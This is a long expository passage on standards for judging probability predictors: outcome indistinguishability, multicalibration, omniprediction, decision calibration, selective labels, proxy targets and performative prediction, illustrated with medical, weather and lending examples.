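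To make this precise, draw a case at random, with features x and real outcome y. Then draw a simulated outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x). A distinguisher is a program A that receives the features and one of the two outcomes, and answers 0 or 1. The predictor p is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if for every A in the class

advantage of A = | Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1] | ≤ ε.

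The idea comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long string of digits. The key determines the whole string, so the string isn't random, but cryptographers accept it as a substitute for random digits if no efficient program can tell the difference. Dwork and colleagues reverse the roles by using a simple model that tosses coins as a substitute for nature, which may follow a complicated deterministic law.

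### A rule that nobody can read

In the paper's main example, the outcome has probability 1 for half of all people and probability 0 for the other half, and no efficient observer can tell from a person's features which half they are in. A cipher could produce such outcomes if each patient's record were encrypted with a secret 128-bit key and the patient survived exactly when the first bit of the result was 1.

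The predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is then wrong by 1/2 about every patient, but no efficient distinguisher has a noticeable advantage against it. Suppose one did, and its probability of answering 1 was 0.1 higher on real cases than on simulated ones. We could then guess a new patient's outcome by running the distinguisher twice, once with each possible outcome. If it answered 1 for only one of them, we would guess that outcome, and otherwise we would toss a coin. We would be right 60% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can efficiently read the rule.

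This differs from world A, where the records contain no information about anyone else. Here, 200 records almost certainly single out one key, and the key gives p\* for everybody. The data therefore determine the true probabilities, although nobody can work them out in practice. Someone with unlimited time could find the key by trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

### Distinguishers are not exams

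A forecaster tries to pass the tests that Sandroni studied, and an ignorant forecaster only has to do as well as the truth does under the least favourable law. A distinguisher has no right answer, and a predictor's simulated outcomes have to make it give each answer as often as real outcomes do. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that estimates the survival rates in two groups of patients and answers 0 with a probability equal to the difference. If the real rates are 80% and 30%, it answers 0 half the time, and it has to do the same on the simulated outcomes. If it never answered 0 on them, the predictor would have hidden the difference between the groups.

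Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, in which the distinguisher receives the real outcome together with either p\*(x) or p(x). Under this standard, a simple distinguisher would expose the constant prediction of 1/2 in the cipher example. It outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the number it receives, and 1 otherwise. The true probabilities in this example always match the outcome, so it always outputs 1 when given them, but only half the time when given 1/2. Dwork and colleagues reject this standard as too demanding, and nobody could run the comparison without knowing p\*.

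### What the medical board may see

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives old patient files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the program's predictions, and the program passes if the board can't tell which. The difficulty of this test depends on what else the board may see.

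| Level | What the board sees besides files and outcomes | A check this allows |
|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | Do patients over 60 survive as often as in the simulation? |
| Sample access | the prediction for each patient on file | Do 70% of the over-60s with a prediction of 70% survive? |
| Oracle access | the prediction for any patient it asks about | Does this outcome fit the predictions for related patients? |
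| Code access | the program's code | Does this outcome fit a pattern in the code? |

Asking about other patients helps only if the board can choose its questions after seeing the file. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the board must ask all its questions beforehand and may keep only short notes, sample access with a suitably enlarged class of distinguishers is just as powerful.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

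A predictor is multiaccurate for a collection of groups if its average prediction in each group is close to the share of ones there. Multicalibration is stricter. For every group S in the collection and every prediction v, it requires

E[y | x is in S and p(x) = v] ≈ v,

apart from combinations with very few cases. The groups may overlap. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced both standards in 2018 in research on fairness, because a predictor can be calibrated for the population as a whole and still misjudge a minority.

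Suppose every patient has a true survival probability of 1/2, and a predictor assigns each patient 0 or 1 as if by coin toss. In any large group chosen independently of the tosses, the average prediction is about 1/2, so the predictor is multiaccurate. But among the patients with a prediction of 1, only about half survive. A board can easily notice this, but only if it sees the predictions as well as the patients' files and outcomes.

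Dwork and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Passing without access amounts to multiaccuracy, and passing with sample access amounts to multicalibration, for closely related classes of groups and distinguishers. A group can be turned into a distinguisher A that outputs 1 if the patient belongs to the group and survives. Its advantage is the group's share of all patients multiplied by the error in the group's average prediction. If the group makes up 10% of patients and its average prediction is off by 0.2, the advantage is 0.02.

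Conversely, each distinguisher defines two groups: the patients for whom it outputs 1 if they survive, and those for whom it outputs 1 if they die. If the predictor's averages are within ε/2 of the truth in both groups, the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε. With sample access, the same argument works after we split the groups by prediction. *Defensive Generation* (2026) reports that later work extended the equivalence to outcomes with more than two values. There are also intermediate standards. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that passing one class of distinguishers, built from loss functions, is exactly as demanding as satisfying both multiaccuracy and calibration over the whole population.

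Multicalibration removes some of the arbitrariness of choosing a reference class, because one predictor can match both the 12% rate for smokers and the 1% rate for marathon runners. It still doesn't determine Clara's risk, because changing the prediction from 0 to 1 for all fifty marathon runners who smoke would move the average prediction by only half a percentage point among runners and a quarter of a point among smokers.

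### Audit and correct

To build such a predictor, Dwork and colleagues start by predicting 1/2 for everyone and look for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. If they find one, they use it to correct the predictions and search again. When no such distinguisher remains, the predictor meets the standard by definition.

Suppose that cancer patients fall into four equally common types, and that everyone of the same type has the same true probability of survival. The auditor can measure survival rates for four overlapping groups: 20% for patients with late-stage cancer, 70% for early-stage, 60% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. Each correction shifts all the predictions in one group by the same amount, so that their average matches the group's survival rate.

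| Correction | Older, late | Older, early | Younger, late | Younger, early | Average squared distance from p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.0900 |
| Late stage: −30 points | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0.0450 |
| Early stage: +20 points | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 0.0250 |
| Younger: +15 points | 20% | 70% | 35% | 85% | 0.0138 |
| Older: −15 points | 5% | 55% | 35% | 85% | 0.0025 |
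| *True probability* | *10%* | *50%* | *30%* | *90%* | *0* |

The auditor never sees the last row or the last column, but every correction brings the predictions closer to p\*. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, calculate by how much. Suppose that a group makes up a share μ of the population and that its average prediction is too low by Δ. Raising every prediction in the group by Δ changes the squared distance for one member by

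(p\* − p)² − (p\* − p − Δ)² = 2Δ(p\* − p) − Δ².

The average of p\* − p over the group is Δ, so the average improvement in the group is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ², and in the whole population it is μΔ². For example, the first correction in the table gives an average improvement of 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 over the whole population. A correction can make some predictions worse, as the second does for older patients with early-stage cancer, but the average always improves. Since the distance can't fall below zero, the number of large corrections is limited.

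Dwork and colleagues' own update works for any distinguisher, not just for groups. If A has the signed advantage Δ, they add

(Δ/2) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))

to each prediction and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. They show that this lowers the average squared distance by at least 3ε²/4. A starting prediction of 1/2 has a squared distance of at most 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) updates, or 133 if ε is 0.05. The limit is the same however complicated p\* is.

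After the fourth correction in the table, all four group averages are right, so the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate for these groups. But its prediction for every patient is still off by 5 percentage points. An auditor who can see the predictions would keep making corrections, because among early-stage patients with a prediction of 55%, only 50% survive. Four more corrections would make all the predictions equal to the true probabilities.

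That result assumes that patients of the same type have the same true probability. If a cipher instead determined who survives, but each type's survival rate stayed the same, the auditor would see the same rates and make the same eight corrections. The average squared distance from p\* would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, and the final predictor would still give every patient the wrong probability.

### What it costs

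With sample access, a fairly small predictor can pass. Each update adds two copies of a distinguisher to the predictor, so if the distinguishers are circuits of size s, a predictor of size O(s/ε²) is enough, where the constant doesn't depend on how outcomes are generated.

With oracle access, the distinguishers query the predictor, so each update must include copies of the previous predictor. If a distinguisher makes q queries, an update needs about 2q + 1 copies. With ten queries, ten updates produce a predictor containing about 17 trillion copies of the original. The general bound on the predictor's size is s × q^O(1/ε²). With code access, Dwork and colleagues prove a bound that is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

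Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that much of this growth is unavoidable. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, and computer scientists believe that counting cliques gets rapidly harder as the cliques get larger. They construct a nature in which the features of each case describe a network and the outcome depends on how many cliques of a certain size it contains. That size is three points in some cases, four in others, and so on.

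A board with oracle access can check a case with large cliques by querying the predictor on cases with slightly smaller ones. For example, the number of four-point cliques that include a given point is the number of triangles among its neighbours. Each check is quick, but a predictor that passes all of them must in effect count the largest cliques. If counting is as hard as people believe, the predictor's running time must grow exponentially in 1/ε. A second result rules out predictors whose running time grows only polynomially, and it needs a weaker assumption about the limits of fast computation.

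Dwork and colleagues conclude from the gap between the levels that where courts or hospitals use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the program. With the same computing power, auditors who can query it can run much stronger checks than auditors who see only its past predictions.

Finding a distinguisher that can tell the current predictor's outputs from reality can also be slow. Checking every distinguisher in the class takes time proportional to the size of the class, and a general shortcut would solve agnostic learning problems that researchers consider very hard.

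The auditor also needs data. Collina and colleagues show that (log N)/ε² records, up to a constant factor, are enough for a fixed list of N tests. Multicalibration needs more because it corresponds to a very long list. To keep the ECE in a group small, a predictor has to pass a separate test for every way of assigning weights of 1 or −1 to the prediction values. With 1/ε values, there are 2^(1/ε) such tests. The logarithm of this number is proportional to 1/ε, so the number of records grows like 1/ε³.

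*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even for predictors that randomise. Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε² records, since a forecaster can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, plain calibration needs ten thousand records and multicalibration needs a million. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² records are enough for multicalibration too, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the forecaster can estimate the average in each.

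The proof uses a simple population with m possible feature values in a row, where m is roughly 1/ε. The true probability rises along the row in uneven steps, and the pattern of steps encodes a secret code word. Because the probability never falls along the row, any prediction v is too high for all values up to some point and too low for all values beyond it. A small collection of groups can together imitate every such dividing point. A predictor with low calibration error in all of these groups must be close enough to p\* to reveal the code word. The word contains about m bits and each record provides at most about 1/m² bits, so about m³ records are necessary.

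In this population, then, multicalibration comes very close to requiring predictions to equal the true probabilities. The forecaster can meet that requirement because every feature value appears many times in m³ records.

Predicting several numbers at once, such as the average blood pressure and temperature of similar patients, takes even more samples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) cites a rate of 1/ε^(d+2) for d such averages. This fits the earlier count of tests, since a grid for d numbers has about (1/ε)^d points. Collina and colleagues address this growth by keeping only the tests that matter for the decisions people will make.

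### Two models that disagree

Corrections of this kind can also resolve conflicts between two models' predictions. Suppose two models have the same average squared loss, but for 10% of patients the first predicts a 70% chance of survival and the second predicts 30%. Whatever the survival rate among these patients, at least one model is off by 0.2 or more. If the rate is 60%, the second model is off by 0.3, and raising its predictions for these patients to 60% lowers its average loss by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009.

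Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They take all the people for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than ε and split them into two groups by which model's prediction is higher. They then compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate in each group and make the correction that lowers the loss most. They repeat this until the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people. The procedure has to end because each correction lowers one model's loss by at least αε²/16.

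Reaching agreement takes about 1/(α³ε²) fresh records, ignoring logarithmic factors, however complex the models are. Estimating the survival rate to within ε in a single group that makes up a share α of people takes about 1/(αε²). If α is 5%, the two sides can therefore agree on 95% of people with about 400 times the data they would need to agree on one group of that size.

Researchers often find models that are equally accurate but disagree about many individuals. Roth and colleagues argue that this happens because people search within a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited depth. The correction may lead outside that class, to a model more accurate than at least one of the originals. So if two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. The argument assumes that both models are meant for the same population, so it wouldn't settle a disagreement between tumour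 models for Leuven and Rome, where the rates themselves may differ.

Roth and colleagues write, "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". If both models assign 1/2 to everyone, they agree from the start, so the procedure makes no corrections in either world A or world B.

Roth and colleagues also discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about the other 99% doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues answer that such cases are rare enough for special treatment. A panel of experts could examine them, or the decision-maker could use whichever prediction is more favourable to Kasey.

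That is reasonable if the 1% are scattered across the population, but they could also be everyone with a particular rare disease. Roth and colleagues prove that the two models' average predictions for a group with share μ differ by at most α/μ + ε. When μ is at most α, this bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit how much the averages can differ.

### A false model that nobody can catch

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their standard, which is that it makes it possible to learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". They see this as a limit on what anyone can learn by observation. They call it futile to try to recover nature's true laws from outcomes when a simple random model would survive every efficient attempt to refute it. They also count it in the standard's favor that a predictor that passes has survived very powerful scrutiny.

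An error that the chosen class of observers cannot detect is harmless only if everyone involved belongs to that class. In the cipher example, an insurer with the key could sell life insurance at a price based on a 50% risk of death, but only to patients who will survive. It would never have to pay out, and its customers could not tell from their own records that 50% was the wrong number for them.

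The class of distinguishers can also change. Apart from identical twins, everyone's genome is unique, but Dwork and colleagues note that it doesn't determine whether someone will repay a loan. If a lender later adds payment histories to the features, new distinguishers become possible and a predictor that used to pass may fail. The lender can continue from the old predictor, and because each correction brings it closer to p\*, the number of large corrections is limited. But the predictions for particular people may change, even after the predictor has passed every test in an earlier class.

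Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*, raises a different complaint, that a single probability doesn't show why the forecaster is uncertain. A prediction of 50% can mean that the outcome is like a coin toss or that the forecaster doesn't know which of two very different situations this is. A Bayesian can express the difference with a distribution over possible probabilities, concentrated near 50% in the first case and split between, say, 5% and 95% in the second. Hullman is writing about calibration, but her point applies equally to outcome indistinguishability, because a single number hides this difference even if no test can distinguish that number from the truth.

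Hullman concedes that it is hard to turn this complaint into a standard, because there is no true distribution over probabilities to compare the forecaster's with. She cites work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues showing that no loss function rewards an honest statement of this second-order uncertainty the way a proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability. Some proposed losses can even reward a predictor for appearing certain. She still thinks stating the uncertainty is worthwhile, because it helps people communicate what they believe and find out why a model failed.

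Ahdritz and colleagues' work, cited in a comment under Hullman's post, makes such statements testable when several independent outcomes are available for each case. Repeated outcomes would also distinguish world A from world B and expose the cipher.

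## Is a predictor correct if people who act on it do well?

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to stay dry without carrying it for nothing, and usually doesn't care whether 20% is the true probability of rain. If people can take a predictor's forecasts at face value and never regret it, perhaps nobody needs any other kind of correctness.

### Taking a forecast at face value

In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, a person loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a wet day. They should carry it whenever the true chance of rain is at least 10%. But they only have a forecast, and it isn't obvious that they should apply the same threshold to the forecast.

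If the forecasts are calibrated, they should. Here is what happens over the ten days on which three calibrated forecasters gave such different numbers.

| Forecaster | Days with umbrella | Total loss the forecasts imply | Actual total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (30% every day) | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Barometer (60% or 0%) | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perfect (100% or 0%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the two benefits of calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the person's loss is what the forecasts led them to expect, and "no regrets" means that no other way of using the same forecasts would have lowered it. Calibrated forecasts are still not equally useful, since the constant forecaster's user loses three and a half times as much as the barometer's.

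The proof applies the same argument to each forecast value, such as 60%. A person who knows only the forecast has the same information on every day with a 60% forecast, so they can't do better than choosing one action for all those days. It rains on 60% of them, so the best action is the one that would be best if each day had a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if taking its forecasts at face value is the best policy for every possible decision.

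The argument fails if the person knows anything besides the forecast. Suppose they can see a clear sky on days 2 and 5, when the barometer forecaster announces 60% and it stays dry. They can then leave the umbrella at home on those days and reduce their loss from 0.2 to zero, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

### What miscalibration costs

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures miscalibration by its effect on people who act on the forecasts. Its calibration decision loss (CDL) is the most that a user could gain on average, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, if the forecaster replaced each forecast with the frequency with which the event occurred when that forecast was made.

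In their example, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40% and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who gets 1 for the right choice about an umbrella and 0 for the wrong one loses nothing by trusting the forecasts, because the forecast and the frequency are always on the same side of 50%. But suppose this person can also stay at home, which is worth 0.61 in any weather. When the forecast is 40%, going out without an umbrella is worth 0.8 on average, but the forecast implies only 0.6, so they stay at home. The same happens with taking an umbrella when the forecast is 60%, so they lose an average of 0.19 every day.

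In general,

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

For the upper bound, suppose a forecast is off by δ. Each action's expected payoff is then off by at most δ. The chosen action may look up to δ better than it is and the best action up to δ worse, so the user loses at most 2δ. For the lower bound, consider someone who names a number a and receives 1 − (a − y)². Correcting the forecasts raises this person's average payoff by the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is at least the square of the average gap.

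Both extremes are possible. If the forecast is always 50% and it rains on 60% of days, the ECE is 0.1. A user who leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 50% is right on 40% of days instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2. If forecasts are instead spread evenly between 10% and 100% and are all ten points too high, the ECE is again 0.1. But a user with a threshold of 50% makes the wrong choice only when the forecast is between 50% and 60%, which happens on one day in nine. Most of those decisions are close calls, so the CDL is only about 0.011.

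Hu and Wu also found a randomised method that makes the CDL shrink roughly like 1/√T over T days for any sequence of weather, which is faster than any method can reduce the ECE. But Gopalan and Hu point out that the CDL, like the ECE, can jump when forecasts barely change and is hard to estimate from samples.

### One user's decisions

A user with a single decision to make doesn't need full calibration. Decision calibration requires only that the forecasts be right on average among the cases that lead to each action:

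E[y | the forecast leads to action a] = E[p(x) | the forecast leads to action a], for every a.

Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to patients whose risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is at least 20%.

| Forecast | Share of patients | Frequency of sepsis | Doctor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15% | none |
| 15% | 30% | 5% | none |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | antibiotics |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | antibiotics |

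The untreated patients have an average forecast of 10% and a 10% rate of sepsis, and for the treated patients both figures are 40%, even though no forecast matches its frequency and the ECE is 0.14. The doctor can therefore correctly predict the average cost of this policy, and can't improve the policy by switching everyone in either group to the other action. Collina and colleagues note that a predictor needs to pass only one test per action to achieve this, far fewer than full calibration requires.

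The same forecasts would mislead a colleague who moves patients to intensive care once their risk reaches 40%. This colleague would move the patients whose actual risk is 30% and leave behind those whose actual risk is 50%.

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced decision calibration for outcomes with many possible values, such as types of skin lesion, where full calibration needs an impractical amount of data. They showed that a forecaster needs far less data to serve every user who chooses among a limited number of actions, and their method improved simulated decisions about skin lesions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that serving all such users is computationally inefficient even when each has only two actions.

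### Every user at once

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more ambitious standard called omniprediction. Suppose a patient's chance of illness is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two blood measurements. A doctor who treats patients whose chance of illness is at least 50% should treat when x₁ is at least x₂, while a doctor with a 10% threshold should treat when x₁ is at least a ninth of x₂. A program trained for only one of these doctors outputs "treat" or "don't treat", and the other doctor can't recover the rule they need from that. An omnipredictor outputs probabilities that both doctors can use.

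Formally, we choose a class C of rival rules, which assign an action to each case, and a family L of losses. The predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

average loss from acting on p ≤ lowest average loss of any rule in C + ε.

Each user chooses the action that would be best if p(x) were the true probability, with at most a small adjustment. The true probabilities p\* satisfy this for every class and every loss.

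Multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a collection, is enough to produce an omnipredictor. We can see why by considering a rival rule that assigns a drug dose to each patient with a forecast of 30%.

1. If the rule gave higher doses on average to patients who turn out to be ill than to those who turn out to be healthy, it would contain information about the outcome that the forecast lacks. Multicalibration, extended from groups to rules with numerical outputs, excludes this. The two average doses must be nearly equal.
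2. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning that an average dose never costs more than the average cost of the separate doses. Then giving every ill patient the ill patients' average dose costs no more than following the rule, and the same is true for the healthy patients.
3. Since the two averages are nearly equal, the rule does hardly better than one dose for everybody. The best single dose for a group in which 30% are ill is the one a user would choose by taking the forecast at face value.

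The forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's loss in advance, but must fix the features, the population, the rival rules and a family of losses. In the original theorem, the losses must be convex and must not change too steeply with the action. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give examples of non-convex losses for which multicalibration is not enough. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers non-convex losses and requires calibration plus multiaccuracy instead of multicalibration.

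More recent work has made omniprediction more efficient. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) reports methods that work on any sequence of outcomes, for any finite list of bounded losses. Their regret over T days grows like √(T log(number of rules × number of losses)), ignoring smaller factors, so having a thousand times as many users adds little regret. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* that one important family of losses has a simple omnipredictor, which takes a single weighted sum of the features and uses a rising curve to convert it into a probability.

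An omnipredictor's forecasts can still be badly wrong. Suppose it rains on half of all days, in a pattern that no rival rule can pick up. A constant forecast of 50% is then an omnipredictor. Now raise the forecast to 100% on the wet days and leave it at 50% on the dry ones. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* shows that moving forecasts towards the truth preserves the guarantee, so this predictor is also an omnipredictor. Yet its average forecast is 75%, and it never rains when the forecast is 50%. The umbrella carrier loses 0.05 a day, and no rival rule would do better, but that is twice the 0.025 the forecasts imply. Nobody would build this predictor by accident, since it takes knowledge of the pattern, but it shows that a predictor can compete well with a class of rules even when its overall average is wrong.

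### Is usefulness the only standard worth having?

To argue that a predictor should be judged by how well its users do, Collina and colleagues ask what makes true probabilities useful. A user who could do no better by distrusting the forecasts probably has no practical reason to complain about them.

A randomised trial can also test directly whether a predictor is useful. A comment under a November 2024 blog post by Hullman cites one by Tarabichi and colleagues (2021), in which a sepsis warning system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3. The commenter adds that models with very good predictions can be useless if they don't fit into the staff's routine. A trial therefore evaluates the predictor together with the hospital's use of it, and a failure needn't mean that the forecasts were wrong.

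One objection is that the standard changes with the user. The same sepsis forecasts, for the same patients, were fine for prescribing antibiotics but harmful for allocating intensive care. A sorting program's correctness doesn't depend on what anyone does with the list. Defenders can reply that omniprediction covers a family of users at once, and that a CDL of zero covers every user who relies on the forecast alone.

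Whether people who act on a predictor do well depends on which rival rules we compare them with. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in a family, acting on its forecasts does at most ε worse than the best rival rule. If the only rivals are constant actions, forecasting 1/2 for everyone is an omnipredictor both in world A, where a secret rule decides who falls ill, and in world B, where fresh coin tosses do. If the rivals include the true probabilities p\* and the family includes squared loss, the predictor's average squared distance from p\* can be at most ε. Being useful compared with every possible rule therefore means being close to the true probabilities, which nobody can check. We can check usefulness against a limited class of rules, but the result depends on the class.

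Another objection, which Zhao and colleagues raise as a warning, is that decision calibration guarantees only an average over the population. Hullman points out that a doctor may have to defend a single decision in court by showing that the available information didn't support a better one. The doctor could show this by knowing p\*(x), but not by knowing that the predictor is calibrated, because two calibrated predictors can give the same patient different numbers.

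Höltgen answers that we should judge policies, not single decisions. This suits a hospital choosing software better than it suits the patient or the court. A forecaster can also make predictions somewhat more specific to the individual by calibrating within smaller groups. In a second post, Hullman doubts that this is realistic when there are many features, and reports that some medical researchers consider calibration for every combination of features utopian. These researchers argue that ordinary calibration is enough to keep a model from doing harm.

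### Doctors who know more than the model

Hullman's main criticism is that the theorem about trusting calibrated forecasts is close to a tautology. It assumes that the user has no information besides the forecast, but hospitals keep doctors involved partly because they expect doctors to notice things that the model can't detect. If doctors had nothing to add, the hospital could automate the decision.

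Extra information lets a doctor improve on the model, and it can also make a calibrated forecast misleading. Suppose the four groups in this table are equally large.

| | Model gives 30% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is worried | 50% fall ill | 40% fall ill |
| Doctor is not worried | 10% fall ill | 80% fall ill |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since the columns average 30% and 60%. But when the doctor is worried, a higher forecast means a *lower* risk. If treatment is worthwhile once the risk reaches 45%, then among the patients she is worried about, the doctor should treat those with a forecast of 30% and not those with a forecast of 60%. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as the forecast rises can't follow this policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated forecasts can in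 this way keep a rational user from ever making optimal decisions.

Their remedy is to calibrate the forecasts separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the table, the model would give 50% and 40% for the worrying patients and 10% and 80% for the others, and the doctor could use these numbers without adjusting them. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with 703 people who played an online card game with a model's help. Players did better when the model's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and recalibrating it this way improved both the alignment and their results. These results may not hold in a hospital, and the method requires people to state their confidence to the program.

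Collina and colleagues instead propose that the model and the doctor take turns stating a probability. Each must be calibrated given both their own number and the other's previous one. Whenever the two numbers differ substantially, the next one has a noticeably lower average squared error. That can't happen many times, so they soon agree on most patients, and the agreed forecast is on average at least as good as either one's initial forecast.

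A calibrated forecast that a model and a doctor agree on may still be less accurate than one based on all their combined information. Suppose the model has the result of one fair coin toss, the doctor has the result of another, and the patient falls ill exactly when the two results differ. Neither result alone gives any information about the outcome, so both forecasts are 50% and the exchange ends immediately. If they had shared the coin results instead of only their forecasts, the doctor could have predicted with certainty whether the patient would fall ill.

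## What if the outcome is never seen, comes too late, or depends on the prediction?

Every standard so far compares predictions with outcomes, which requires somebody to observe the outcomes and is simplest when the predictions don't affect them. When a bank scores loan applicants, often neither condition holds.

### Borrowers the bank turned away

Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 applicants a 30% chance of default. A loan officer interviews them, lends to the 400 who make a good impression, and refuses the other 600. Of the 400 borrowers, 40 default, or 10%. This doesn't show that the forecast was too high, because nobody knows how many of the other 600 would have defaulted if they had received loans. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants could have been anywhere from 4%, if none of the 600 had defaulted, to 64%, if all of them had.

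Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label. Judges face it too, since no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, which would still run from 4% to 64% with a million applicants. A predictor could pass every calibration test on the borrowers and still be wrong about all the other applicants.

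The officer refused applicants because of something in the interview that the features don't record. If the officer judges risk well, the refused applicants are riskier than borrowers with the same features, and the bank would be wrong to assume that the two groups are alike.

To find out, the bank can lend to some of them at random. Suppose it lends to 100 of the 600, and 42 default. The estimated rate for the whole group is then

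(40 + 0.42 × 600) / 1,000 ≈ 29%,

give or take about six percentage points, so the forecast of 30% was about right after all. The bank has paid for this knowledge with 42 bad loans, and few judges would release defendants at random. A cheaper method relies on differences between officers. If chance decides which officer an applicant meets, a lenient officer's borrowers will include people whom a strict one would have refused. Applicants whom every officer refuses still never show an outcome.

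### Cost in place of need

In other cases everybody has a recorded outcome, but it isn't the one people want to predict. American health systems wanted to give extra care to the patients with the greatest health needs, and used a commercial program to choose them. No record contains those needs, so the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for nearly 50,000 patients of a large hospital. At any given score, Black and White patients later cost about the same, so the scores were fair forecasts of cost. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers linked to unequal access to care.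 They calculated that if the program had enrolled patients by illness, the Black share of enrolled patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who checked calibration separately for each race would have found little wrong, because that check uses the same recorded costs. None of the standards for predictors tests the choice of y. Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the program's maker on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the disparity by 84%. But a count of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for need, because it gives mild and severe conditions equal weight.

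The outcome of a thirty-year mortgage can take thirty years to observe, so a bank might train its predictor on a stand-in, such as payments missed in the first two years. That predictor could be perfectly calibrated for early missed payments and still misestimate the long-term risk of borrowers whose low introductory rate ends in year three.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce predictions that influence what they predict. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and later looks wrong because the measures worked.

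One could defend the epidemic forecast as a description of what would have happened if nobody had acted, but nobody saw that outcome, just as nobody saw what the refused borrowers would have done. The alternative is to forecast what will happen given that people respond to the forecast.

Suppose that when the bank gives a group of borrowers a default probability of p and sets their interest rate accordingly, they actually default with probability

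q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

| Forecast p | Resulting probability q | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the default rate it produces. The bank can find this forecast by retraining. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0, it observes a default rate of 20% and changes the forecast to 0.2. The rate then rises to 30%, the next forecast is 0.3, and each further retraining halves the distance to 0.4.

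Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor stable if no other predictor would have a lower loss on the cases that result from using it. At 0.4 the bank has no reason to revise its forecast. They call a predictor optimal if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is judged on the cases that result from its *own* use. Here that loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.1p,

which is lowest at p = 0. A forecast of 0 is plainly miscalibrated, since a fifth of the borrowers default. But it halves the default rate compared with the stable forecast, and the rarer defaults are easier to predict.

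The optimal forecast happens to be better for the borrowers in this example. Suppose the same formula describes pupils who work harder when their teacher expects them to pass an exam. With a forecast of 1, 70% of them pass, more than with any other forecast, yet this forecast has the highest loss. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. When the forecast does affect the outcome, they can also lower the loss by making the outcome more predictable.

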